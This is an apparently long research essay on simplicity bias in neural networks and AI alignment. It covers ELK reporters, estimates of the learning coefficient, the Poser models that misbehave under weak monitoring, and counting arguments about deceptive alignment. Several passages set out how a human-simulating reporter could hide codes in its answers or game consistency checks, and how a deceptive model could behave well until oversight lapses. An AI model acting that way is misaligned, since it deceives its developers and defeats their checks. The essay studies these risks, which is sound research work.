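In the SmartVault, the truthful reporter and the human simulator fit correct training answers equally well, so more of the same questions favor whichever reporter has the lower λ. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a separate advantage. Suppose one yes-or-no label in a thousand is wrong and the human simulator predicts every label exactly. A truthful reporter that allows for this error rate has a loss about 0.0079 higher per question. To compensate, its λ would have to be about 9 lower with 10,000 questions and about 69 lower with 100,000.

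### Estimating λ in real networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most real networks. Lau and colleagues estimate it by making small random changes to the trained network and averaging the loss of the results:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss after the changes - loss of the trained network)

A noisy form of gradient descent changes the parameters while pulling them back toward the trained network. If these changes hardly raise the loss, λ is small.

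They first tested this on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, because the true value of λ is known for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) each lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. The true λ for ResNet18 is unknown, so only the relative sizes of its estimates are informative.

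*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also connects λ to a separate notion of simplicity, which is how far one can compress a model's parameters, for instance by storing them with less precision. It reports that estimates of λ closely track this compressibility in the Pythia family of language models. This makes it more plausible that volume and description length are related in language models, but the paper measures how far a whole model can be compressed, not the length of the shortest description of one behavior.

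The two ways of measuring volume also give different estimates of how fast volume shrinks as the cutoff is lowered. Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's local volume shrank about as fast as it would for an ordinary bowl, with an exponent near d/2, while studies of the local learning coefficient find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which limits how much flat directions contribute. If the exponent is the same for every network, differences in local volume must come from the constant c.

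### When the simple solution is the bad one

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the formula that combines loss and λ to argue that simplicity bias could work against AI alignment. They suppose that the training data specify the intended behavior perfectly, so that an aligned model has the lowest possible loss. Even then, a misaligned model with slightly higher loss could be more probable if its λ is low enough, as the simple solution is at 10,000 examples in the table.

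They expect such cases because human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that gives the right answer in most training cases could need fewer effective parameters than a model that has learned the values themselves. The misaligned model may therefore have the lower λ, but they do not estimate λ for either model. Their example is also more favorable than the SmartVault, because enough data makes the aligned model more probable.

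The formula describes Bayesian inference, and SGD need not follow it, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which training behaved similarly. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. When the training data contained a moderate variety of rules, the transformers at first behaved like ridge regression, a general method for fitting linear rules, and later specialized in the rules in that data. The general solution had the lower estimated λ, and the specialized one had the lower loss, so more training had a similar effect to more data in the formula. But in this experiment, only the simpler solution generalized.

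### Good networks with small volume

Solutions with small local volume are often called "sharp", because small changes to their parameters quickly raise the loss. Fan, Sandlund and Ko show in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that some of the best networks are sharp. They trained networks on 60 to 60,000 MNIST digits, then measured the volume around each network using only the loss on a small training set.

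Measured on the 60-image set, networks trained on only those images had much larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, although both fit the 60 images. The networks trained on 60 images had a test accuracy of 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for those trained on all the data. The better networks were also solutions for the small training set, but their volumes were so small that training on it did not find them. As the training set grew, the volumes of the poor networks shrank faster than those of the better ones, until the better networks had the largest volumes.

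Networks trained on additional examples with wrong labels had small volumes too. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding only about 3 percent mislabeled examples usually reduced the volume noticeably. A small local volume can therefore belong to an unusually good network or an unusually bad one. Fan and colleagues expect most sharp solutions to be bad.

On two other problems, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral, training sometimes found networks with less local volume than those trained on more data. This does not refute the volume hypothesis, because many small regions can have a large combined volume. The differences were also about as large as the variation between random seeds. In a modular arithmetic run that showed grokking, local volume shrank steadily as test accuracy rose from poor to good. This could be consistent with the glass account of grokking, which holds that generalizing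 solutions occupy more total volume.

### Wanted and unwanted behavior in large models

Nobody seems to have compared the total volumes of a wanted and an unwanted behavior in a large language model. The closest experiment compared local volumes in models that Clymer, Juang and Field built for *Poser* (2024), a paper that tests methods for detecting misalignment. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half of the copies always behaved well, and the other half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught, for example because monitoring was weak. Adding noise to the models' internal signals identified the bad model in 98 percent of the 324 possible pairs of one good and one bad model.

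EleutherAI added noise to the weights instead, expecting the behavior of misaligned models to change more easily. On average, their behavior changed slightly less than that of the aligned models, which would mean a slightly larger local volume. But the difference was too small and inconsistent to identify misaligned models well. EleutherAI also tried to detect unusual inputs by their small local volumes, but did worse than chance. The group has no current plans to continue this work.

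This experiment does not show which behavior training would favor. Clymer and colleagues trained the good and bad models on different answers, so the two kinds of model did not fit the same training data. The measurements also cover only the neighborhoods of particular fine-tuned models, not all the ways a network could behave well or badly.

Other studies measure how far random changes can move a model's weights before it stops behaving safely. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B-chat stayed safe after small random changes to its weights but abruptly became unsafe beyond a certain distance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a score based on this test as a measure of the safe region's volume. The score averages the safety margin over random directions, whereas volume scales with distance raised to the power of the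 number of parameters. If the safe region of a model with 7 billion parameters extended 10 percent farther in every direction, its volume would be about 10^290,000,000 times as large, but the score would change only modestly.

Bad behavior can also be robust. A model can fit harmful training data from one narrow domain by misbehaving only in that domain or by misbehaving in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the two. General misalignment had the lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, although the experiment did not measure the volume of either solution.

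## Which reporter is simpler, the truthful one or the human simulator?

Nobody has measured the volume of either SmartVault reporter. Researchers instead argue about description length, the number of bits it takes to specify each reporter given the predictor.

### A dictionary or a model of a person

Christiano and colleagues first give reasons to expect the truthful reporter to be shorter. For each human concept, such as the diamond's location, the truthful reporter specifies which of the predictor's variables to look at and how to combine them. The human simulator needs the human's beliefs about how all these concepts depend on each other and on what the camera shows. It also needs a procedure for inferring what most likely happened in a given video.

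The difference in complexity is larger if the reporter answers only one kind of question. A truthful reporter for "Is the diamond in the room?" needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of the human model, because almost anything in the video could change the human's mind. A narrow truthful reporter might be useful beyond its one question, since a developer could train a general reporter to agree with it.

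ARC's counterexample is that the human simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the truthful reporter's length also depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose a human asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. It probably gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for fields. ARC sees no obvious upper limit. It concedes that the example is unrealistic and that the finite complexity of the physical world would eventually limit the length, but it finds it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing neural networks.

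An example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a human has 1,000 concepts, describing how each one depends on the others takes 50 bits per concept, and the inference procedure takes 10,000 bits. The simulator then needs 60,000 bits, whatever the predictor is like.

| Bits to locate one concept in the predictor | Truthful reporter, all 1,000 concepts | Truthful reporter, one question with 5 concepts | Human simulator |
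|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

Restricting the reporter to one question raises the break-even point from 60 bits per concept to 12,000, but there still is one.

ARC also works out a precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to a few fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and explain the changes with a short list of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The truthful reporter has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each object, while the simulator has to contain the rules for how the objects behave. If the patterns become larger, the list of cells grows in proportion but the rules of behavior grow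 more slowly, so the simulator can end up shorter than the truthful reporter.

This conclusion assumes that the truthful reporter lists each pattern cell by cell, but the shortest description may not do that. Given the rules of the grid, "the smallest pattern that moves diagonally" is enough to identify the five-cell object. A few facts about how a much larger object behaves might identify it too. ARC discusses a similar idea for a predictor that represents the world in terms of quarks. A reporter could define diamond as a rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, then use a search procedure to find the arrangement that fits.

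If such facts are enough, the length of the translation has a limit that does not depend on the size of the predictor, though the search might take far too long to run. ARC's counterexample is therefore weaker against Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, than against measures that count the parts of a finished network. The search might also find the wrong thing, because "whatever a human would take for a diamond" fits the same facts.

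### A predictor that already contains people

The table's figure of 60,000 bits applies only if the reporter has to describe a human from scratch. Christiano had pointed out earlier in 2021 that this may be unnecessary. A predictor of a world with people in it already has to model what they say and do. The human simulator then only has to find that model, give it the video and the question, and read off the reply. This undermines the main reason for expecting the truthful reporter to be shorter. In Christiano's illustrative numbers, the truthful reporter adds 10,000 bits to the predictor and the human simulator adds only 1,000.

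How many bits the simulator saves depends on what the predictor models. A predictor that forecasts footage of a vault has to model thieves to some extent, but it may contain little information about how the people who label the training data judge a video. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people probably contains much more of that information. If the predictor represents people as collections of atoms, the simulator also has to translate that representation to find a person's reply, but it only has to translate the words spoken, not every human concept. The truthful reporter might also save bits by using the predictor's model of people to work out what they mean by "diamond".

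ARC did not make this its main counterexample. If developers prevented the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still build its own, which might be shorter than the translation. ARC also doubts that the predictor's model of people makes the problem easier, because both reporters can use it.

Christiano proposed a way to make the translation "pay for itself". A correct account of how words relate to the world contains a lot of information about how people talk, so it should make people easier to describe. Suppose the predictor takes N bits, where N is a trillion. Adding the human simulator gives N + 1,000 bits, and adding the truthful reporter gives N + 10,000. The proposal builds a model that contains both reporters in two stages:

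1. Specify half of the predictor and both reporters, for N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Specify the other half, which includes the people, on the condition that the two reporters agree on the training questions.

If only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people uses language correctly, the condition reduces the number of bits needed for stage 2 by 10,000, to N/2 - 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human simulator alone.

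Even if everything works, this only removes the truthful reporter's disadvantage. To give it an advantage, Christiano would add a more careful labeling process that catches the mistakes of a simpler one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked with Christiano on these ideas, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Christiano also concluded that the method, as it stood, would fail when the predictor and the human model the world very differently, because a newly built simulator could then be shorter than the translation.

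### From bits to odds

To turn a difference in length into odds, we have to assume how volume depends on length. Suppose each reporter's volume is proportional to 2^(-aK), where K is its length in bits given the predictor and a is the slope from the simplicity-bias bound. If both reporters fit every label, the odds of the truthful reporter over the simulator are 2^(a × d) to 1, where d is the number of bits by which the truthful reporter is shorter.

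Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates how a single one can rule out a reporter that always tells the truth. The truthful reporter can remain in contention by allowing for a small fraction ε of wrong labels, at a cost for each yes-or-no question of

-ε log2 ε - (1 - ε) log2(1 - ε) bits

If E is the total cost over all the questions, and the simulator predicts every label exactly, then

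log2(odds of truthful to simulator) = a × d - E

The table assumes 10,000 training questions and a truthful reporter that is 100 bits shorter than the human simulator. It compares a slope of 1, for random programs, with the slope of 0.38 that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted for a small neural network.

| Wrong labels | Cost E in bits | Odds if a = 1 | Odds if a = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^30 to 1 for truthful | 2.7 × 10^11 to 1 for truthful |
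| 1 | 15 | 5 × 10^25 to 1 for truthful | 10^7 to 1 for truthful |
| 3 | 39 | 1.7 × 10^18 to 1 for truthful | 2.7 to 1 for simulator |
| 10 | 114 | 17,000 to 1 for simulator | 8 × 10^22 to 1 for simulator |

At the lower slope, three wrong labels in 10,000 cancel a preference of 270 billion to one for the truthful reporter. The lower slope shrinks the truthful reporter's advantage from having a shorter description, but not its penalty from the wrong labels. More data with the same error rate makes this worse, because the penalty grows with the number of questions while the difference in description length stays the same.

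The shorter the truthful reporter is relative to the simulator, the more wrong labels it can tolerate. If it were 9,000 bits shorter, it could tolerate about 300 at a slope of 0.38 and an error rate of one in a thousand. But if Christiano's illustrative numbers are right, the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter, and the odds would favor it by about 10^1,030 to 1 even with no wrong labels.

Labeling mistakes favor the simulator over the truthful reporter only if the simulator can predict them. If a labeler presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict it, and both lose equally. If a labeler always misses the same camera trick, the simulator can match the wrong label, while the truthful reporter can't. A simulator that predicts only some of the mistakes gets a smaller advantage than the table shows.

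Christiano and colleagues estimate that if the truthful reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate in the data must be well below one in 10,000. They suggest counting an answer as wrong only if a human is confident that another answer is clearly better. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a human's judgment might be mistaken, and recheck any example that has an unusually large effect on the reporter. They give data errors less attention because they expect any method that favors the truthful reporter on perfect data to tolerate some errors. In the example with a slope of 0.38, the method tolerates two errors.

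### Faster instead of shorter

Developers could also change what training favors. ARC considers penalizing computation time, which could favor the truthful reporter. To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer what a human would conclude from the whole video, while the truthful reporter might only need to look up a few variables.

Looking up an answer can also be slow, for example if the predictor has 10^13 variables and the answer depends on many of them. But the truthful reporter can reuse the predictor's inference about what happened, while the simulator has to do its own inference in human terms, which takes longer for harder questions.

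The outcome therefore depends on the training questions. If quick inference can answer all of them, the simulator's running time is fixed, and translation from a large enough predictor takes longer. Extremely hard questions do not necessarily help either. For example, neither reporter can decipher an encrypted message shown on camera. The developer needs questions whose answers are hard to infer from the video but already computed by the predictor. Translation also has to save more time than any other shortcut. ARC could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and it considered this penalty more promising than those it had examined earlier.

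A related penalty applies to reporters that read variables the predictor computes late. The truthful reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator also needs the variables for the rest of the video, because the human might see a clue at the end.

In ARC's counterexample, a robber hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has inferred the hack, it is clear that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond is safe or that the human will believe it is. This reporter would be faster than the truthful one, but wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

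A developer can also look for strange patterns across many answers. ARC describes an action that looks harmless but leads to camera tampering 49 percent of the time, while the vault stops the robber 1 percent of the time. The diamond looks safe in about half the cases. The human does not know that the action helps with tampering, and thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a safe diamond in about 25 percent. It reports both in only 0.5 percent, although two unrelated events with these frequencies would coincide in about 6 percent. The truthful reporter's answers do not have this pattern, so penalizing the pattern would favor truthfulness.

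But a more elaborate simulator could search for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. ARC suspects that a bad reporter can always pass consistency checks in some way like this. ARC is much less sure that this would always be faster than telling the truth.

### Counting gates

Hubinger favors measuring simplicity by the size of a Boolean circuit, which combines description length and computation. The circuit is made of simple logic gates and has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times needs a thousand copies. The circuit prior gives each reporter a probability of 2^-c, where c is the number of gates. Under this prior, the truthful reporter is more probable than the simulator only if its circuit is smaller.

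A later proposal, which Hubinger helped develop, adds a term based on one of ARC's ideas. A truthful reporter works only with the predictor it was built to translate, while a human simulator works with almost any predictor that produces the same video. ARC had therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. This penalty fails if a simulator checks whether it has the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it does not. In ARC's original version, the simulator only needs to check the predictor's size and give nonsense answers if the predictor is smaller than expected.

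The revised measure is called the circuit distillation prior. Each reporter's score is roughly

number of gates in the reporter - number of gates in the smallest predictor with which it still answers the training questions correctly

Lower scores are better. The truthful reporter relies on the predictor for almost all the work of finding the answers, so it needs the whole predictor. The simulator needs only the part that models people. Suppose the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, of which 100,000 model people, and the simulator has 300,000 gates of its own. The simulator's score is 300,000 - 100,000 = 200,000. The truthful reporter's score is its own gate count minus 1,000,000, so it beats the simulator if it has fewer than 1,200,000 gates. Under the plain circuit prior, it would need fewer than 300,000 gates to beat the simulator.

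Checking the predictor gate by gate does not help the simulator under this measure, because each check adds at least one gate to the reporter and at most one gate to the smallest predictor the reporter works with. A more efficient check could help. If 50,000 gates could verify the entire predictor, the simulator's score would fall to 350,000 - 1,000,000 = -650,000, and the truthful reporter would need fewer than 350,000 gates to beat it. The proposal gives reasons to doubt that such an efficient check exists, but no proof.

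The truthful reporter still scores worse than the human simulator if the translation is much larger than the predictor, which can happen when the predictor is very simple. ARC expects the reporter to usually be much simpler than the predictor, and in that case this approach looks more promising. But the proposal does not include a way to make SGD follow such a prior.

### Rewarding informative answers

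In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Proposals in one group would reward the reporter for varied answers. If two worlds produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, only the truthful reporter's answers differ between them. Rewarding answers that are hard to predict, or that change with the predictor's state, might therefore favor the truthful reporter.

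A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a human who sees the video thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the diamond is safe. The reporter takes arbitrary digits from the predictor's state and uses them to answer "safe" 95 percent of the time and "stolen" 5 percent of the time. Its answers vary between worlds that look identical on camera, but the variation is unrelated to whether the diamond was stolen. This behavior does not show up on the training data, because they include only questions that humans can answer with confidence.

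Other proposals would reward answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could do well by hiding a code in its answers, either by varying the wording of the same answer or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that humans cannot check, such as those about events on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to versions that prevented the simplest codes, but it could still describe situations in which those versions would fail.

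Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera in a series of thefts, faster each time. In the first nine thefts a human can see the screen go up, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The truthful reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The requirement helps only if similar worlds correspond to similar states of the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in what the state means.

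Most of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler and faster than the truthful reporter, and then make a small addition to it. If the simulator is 40,000 bits shorter and needs 500 more bits to produce the random variation that a proposal rewards, it is still 39,500 bits shorter. But if it starts only 100 bits shorter, the same addition makes it 400 bits longer than the truthful reporter. The counterexamples show that these proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but a proposal could still help when the two reporters are close in length.

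### Does volume follow description length?

All the odds above assume that a reporter's volume depends on its length. The evidence for this comes from small maps and networks, where complexity alone did not reliably predict which of two outputs was more common. For transformers on long inputs, some functions with very short descriptions have zero volume.

A reporter's architecture can also reverse the ranking. A short program may run for a long time, but a network without loops has a fixed number of steps for each answer. The instruction to search for an arrangement of quarks that behaves like diamond is short, but a network of ordinary size could not run the search. It would have to store the result, which might take many more parameters. Similarly, a short description of human inference might require a large network. The number of units or gates a reporter needs is probably a better guide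 to its volume than the length of its shortest program. The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues gives some support for this, because it sets a lower bound on the volume of a function that needs few units, but it sets no upper bound for a function that needs many.

In the extreme case, the reporter is a single weighted sum of the predictor's internal signals. A weighted sum cannot simulate a human by itself, so if the predictor does not already represent human beliefs, the human simulator has zero volume. The truthful reporter may also have zero volume, if the diamond's location is a complicated function of those signals. If the predictor has one signal for "there is a diamond" and another for "a human thinks there is a diamond", both reporters are equally simple. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest that the signals' relationships to other parts of the network might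 distinguish them.

The odds above also compare only one reporter of each kind. A reporter could simulate many kinds of human, such as an average observer, a careful expert or an expert with AI assistance, and some of these simulators give the same answers on all the training questions. If a million such simulators had equal volume, their combined volume would be a million times that of any one of them, an advantage of about 20 bits. There may also be many truthful reporters, and reporters that tell the truth on some topics and imitate humans on others.

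### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers usually make a reporter by fine-tuning a network that they have already trained. The relevant probability is then over changes to that network rather than over fresh random parameters. If θ0 is the pretrained setting and q(δ) is the density of random changes δ, the volume of a function f becomes

P(f | θ0) = ∫ 1[f_(θ0 + δ) = f] q(δ) dδ

If q is a Gaussian centered on zero, functions that require large changes have little volume. Christiano similarly models SGD as fitting the data with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters. This is an approximation, and real fine-tuning can depart from it just as ordinary training departs from the Bayesian posterior.

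The unit with one input shows how much the starting parameters matter. Suppose earlier training left it with w = -2 and b = -0.5, so it always outputs 0. A developer now wants f(0) = 1, draws Gaussian changes to both parameters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and keeps the first draw that fits. With fresh parameters, "always 1" was three times as likely as negation. Now negation is nearly 800 times as likely as "always 1", even though the functions and their descriptions are the same, because a modest change makes b positive but usually leaves w + b well below 0.

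Nobody knows whether pretraining makes a reporter more likely, in practice, to be truthful or to simulate a human. A language model trained to continue human text already does much of what a human simulator has to do. It may also represent facts in a way that would let it answer truthfully after a small change. ARC thinks that a reporter trained together with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. Pretraining also reduces the number of labeled examples a reporter needs, which leaves fewer chances for a labeling error. But ARC warns against getting this benefit by letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, because sharing might itself favor the simulator.

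One prize-winning idea is meant to make the starting point favor the truthful reporter. A developer would train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and require only the change from one reporter to the next to be simple. With a weak predictor, translating what the predictor knows might be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to remain truthful, while switching to human simulation would require adding a whole human model. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason.

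The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of modeling the world, such as modeling whole objects as well as individual cells in the Game of Life. It might give the new method only a little weight in its forecasts at first, so the predictor changes gradually. The reporter can't change gradually, because it needs a complete dictionary for the new method as soon as it starts to translate from it. If that dictionary is longer than a human simulator, the simpler update is to keep the old translation and imitate humans wherever the predictor uses the new method. Such a reporter would answer truthfully about some facts and repeat human mistakes about others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

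## Counting and simplicity arguments about deceptive models

A human simulator gives wrong answers because it copies human judgment, and it need not have any other goal. A deceptive model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, once training can no longer change it. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) explains the difference with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A child inherits a large business and must hire someone to run it. Some applicants want to help. Others, like the human simulator, will do whatever keeps the child happy, and others, like the deceptive model, pretend to help until they control the business.

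An aligned model, which pursues what its developers intend, can give exactly the same outputs in training as a deceptive one. Both are then consistent with the training data, so only the training method can make one more likely than the other.

### Many goals, one behavior

Hubinger considered two ways training might work. In the first, the result depends heavily on the order in which a model acquires its abilities, so different runs can produce very different models. In the second, every run ends at roughly the same simple solution. He leaned slightly toward the second, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD and the Bayesian posterior mostly favor the same functions.

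In that picture, a model has three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure that searches for ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well on hard enough tasks needs good versions of the first two, so he assumes they take the same number of bits in every model and compares only the goals.

An aligned model could store a full description of what the developers want, which is long if their wishes are complicated. It could instead store a pointer, an instruction to find out what certain people want and do that. The pointer is shorter, but it has to identify the right people and the right sense of "want". Hubinger compares a model that uses a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

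A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting as many gold coins as possible over all of the future. If it understands how training works, it can infer that behaving well now will let it collect coins later. It uses its knowledge of the world to work out the developers' wishes while it runs, rather than storing them as its goal, so the goal can stay very short however complicated those wishes are. Hubinger concludes that a strong preference for simplicity favors deception once the training objective is complicated enough.

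Deceptive models have to spend extra computation on this reasoning, so a preference for fast models in training would make them less likely. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a preference, and cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

He also says that the size of aligned models' disadvantage matters a great deal and that nobody knows how large it is. Modest changes to training might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage, but a 10,000-bit one might require a fundamentally different method. If each bit halves the volume, these disadvantages correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1 and 10^3,010 to 1 against aligned models.

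His argument for the path-dependent picture is about the steps training takes, not about volume. Suppose a model first acquires rough goals, such as picking up gold coins, and then learns how its training works. Refining those goals until they match the developers' wishes takes many steps, each helping less than the last. Making one of the goals long-term is a small change, and it immediately gives the model a reason to behave as well as it knows how. If training works like this, P_SGD for deceptive models could be much higher than their posterior probability. Hubinger presents this as a plausible story and has no experiment that shows it happening.

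### Addition and overfitting

The talk also contains a quicker version of the simplicity argument, which counts models. There is essentially one way for a model to want exactly what the developers want, and there are a great many ways for it to want something else and hide it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, meaning they fit their training data but fail on new data.

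Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right. If all the functions that fit were equally likely, the network would have had no realistic chance of learning to add, yet such networks do generalize.

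Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them does not explain why networks generalize well. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded classifiers for failing on a separate set of images. These classifiers fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on test images, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, even though many of the bad networks were close by in parameter space.

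Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favor one. They are right that the principle fails for functions, since some functions in the seven-input network had volumes many orders of magnitude larger than others.

### Counting programs instead

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger objected that his argument did not count functions. He offered an exercise in which a learner sees points on a straight line and can either learn the line or memorize the points. There seem to be endlessly many ways to memorize, because a memorizer can do anything between the points. But he says it is a mistake to claim that there is only one way to learn the line. Many programs compute it, including a short one followed by any amount of irrelevant text.

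We can apply this to addition by choosing programs bit by bit at random, as in the coding theorem. A table of 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, at 14.3 bits per answer. If a program that adds takes 500 bits, it is more than 10^4,000 times as likely as the table. A memorizer can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 problems, but this does not make memorizing more likely overall. Each additional answer can be specified in 19,999 ways, and specifying it makes each program 19,999 times less likely, so the total probability stays the same.

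Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, so the overfitting example does not refute an argument based on counting programs. Also, unlike a memorizer, a deceptive model needs no table of training answers. It could be a short program that does well on every ordinary test.

It is less clear whether Hubinger's talk made this argument. One critic in the discussion quoted the talk's passage about how many models of each kind there are. But a commenter on the companion essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* wrote that people associated with counting arguments do not endorse the version that counts functions.

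The more important objection is that a neural network is not a random program. One of the essay's two authors saw no reason why conclusions about Turing machines, the idealized computers in this theory, should apply to neural networks. Hubinger accepts that one could count settings of a network's parameters instead, but he thinks nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it. A theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues supports part of the analogy with random programs, because units a network doesn't need leave many parameters free. But it doesn't give the volume of parameter space that a deceptive or an aligned model takes up.

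Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning must favor networks that generalize as humans want, or it would not be economically useful. A commenter replied that developers have learned to predict how networks generalize and collect more varied data when a network generalizes badly. This works for faults that developers can see, but a deceptive model behaves well on the tests they run. The commercial success of deep learning is therefore weak evidence about how often training would produce a deceptive model.

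### A class and its simplest member

Hubinger estimates the probability of each class of models from its simplest member. This works if the more complex members add little to the class's total probability, but a class can also be probable because it has many moderately complex members.

Suppose a random program contains a field for its goal. The only aligned goal takes 20 bits to specify. A deceptive goal takes 10 bits to encode "pursue the following in the long term" and another 15 bits to encode what to pursue, where any 15-bit string is a valid choice.

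| | Aligned | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the simplest goal | 20 | 25 |
| Volume of one goal | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 33,554,432 |
| Number of goals | 1 | 32,768 |
| Total volume | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 |

A random draw is 1,024 times as likely to give a deceptive goal as the aligned one, even though the aligned goal has 32 times the volume of any single deceptive goal. The last 15 bits do not affect whether the model is deceptive, so there are 32,768 deceptive goals. Comparing only the simplest goal of each kind would wrongly suggest that the aligned goal is more likely.

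The number of deceptive goals matters even more when the slope is below 1. The slope from the seven-input network is 0.38. If volume is proportional to 2^(-0.38K), the aligned goal has less than four times the volume of each deceptive goal, and the odds for the deceptive class rise to about 8,800 to 1.

The same sum can also favor the aligned class. If the developers would accept any of a million different aligned goals of 20 bits each, those goals have a combined volume near 1 and far outweigh the deceptive goals, though they would take up nearly all of the 2^20 strings of that length. Even 2,000 such goals would give the aligned class about twice the deceptive volume. Hubinger assumes in his quick count that there is essentially one, which may be too strict if many slightly different goals would be safe.

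Belrose and Pope reject the idea of a goal field. They think a network learns many habits that are triggered by particular situations, and that a "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behavior. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for several surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system compared vastly more plans, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a scheme to avoid lawsuits. Some commenters answered that people also lack a goal field and still pursue long-term schemes. Deceptive models may therefore be possible without a goal field, but the numbers in the table would then be meaningless.

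Two more of their objections concern networks directly. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with the input, whereas a deceptive model must change its behavior abruptly in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Deception may also take more steps of reasoning than a network can easily carry out if it works like a collection of shallow networks. But the models that Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned misbehaved selectively when monitoring was weak, so networks can represent this kind of switch. We don't know how much the switch reduces the volume of parameter space a model occupies.

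### Fifty parameters out of a trillion

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines what "simple" means in these arguments. It can mean that the network's algorithm would be short if written in a programming language such as Python, though the length then depends on the language. It can mean that the algorithm uses few of the network's parameters, which is the meaning Carlsmith prefers. Or it can mean "probable". The hypothesis that a murderer is a man is simpler than the hypothesis that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but only because more suspects fit it. Deceptive models could be simple as a group in this last sense even if each one is complicated.

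Carlsmith cites Mingard's work as evidence that random parameters tend to produce simple functions. He suspects the theoretical bound behind it is circular but finds the experiments with Lempel–Ziv complexity more substantive.

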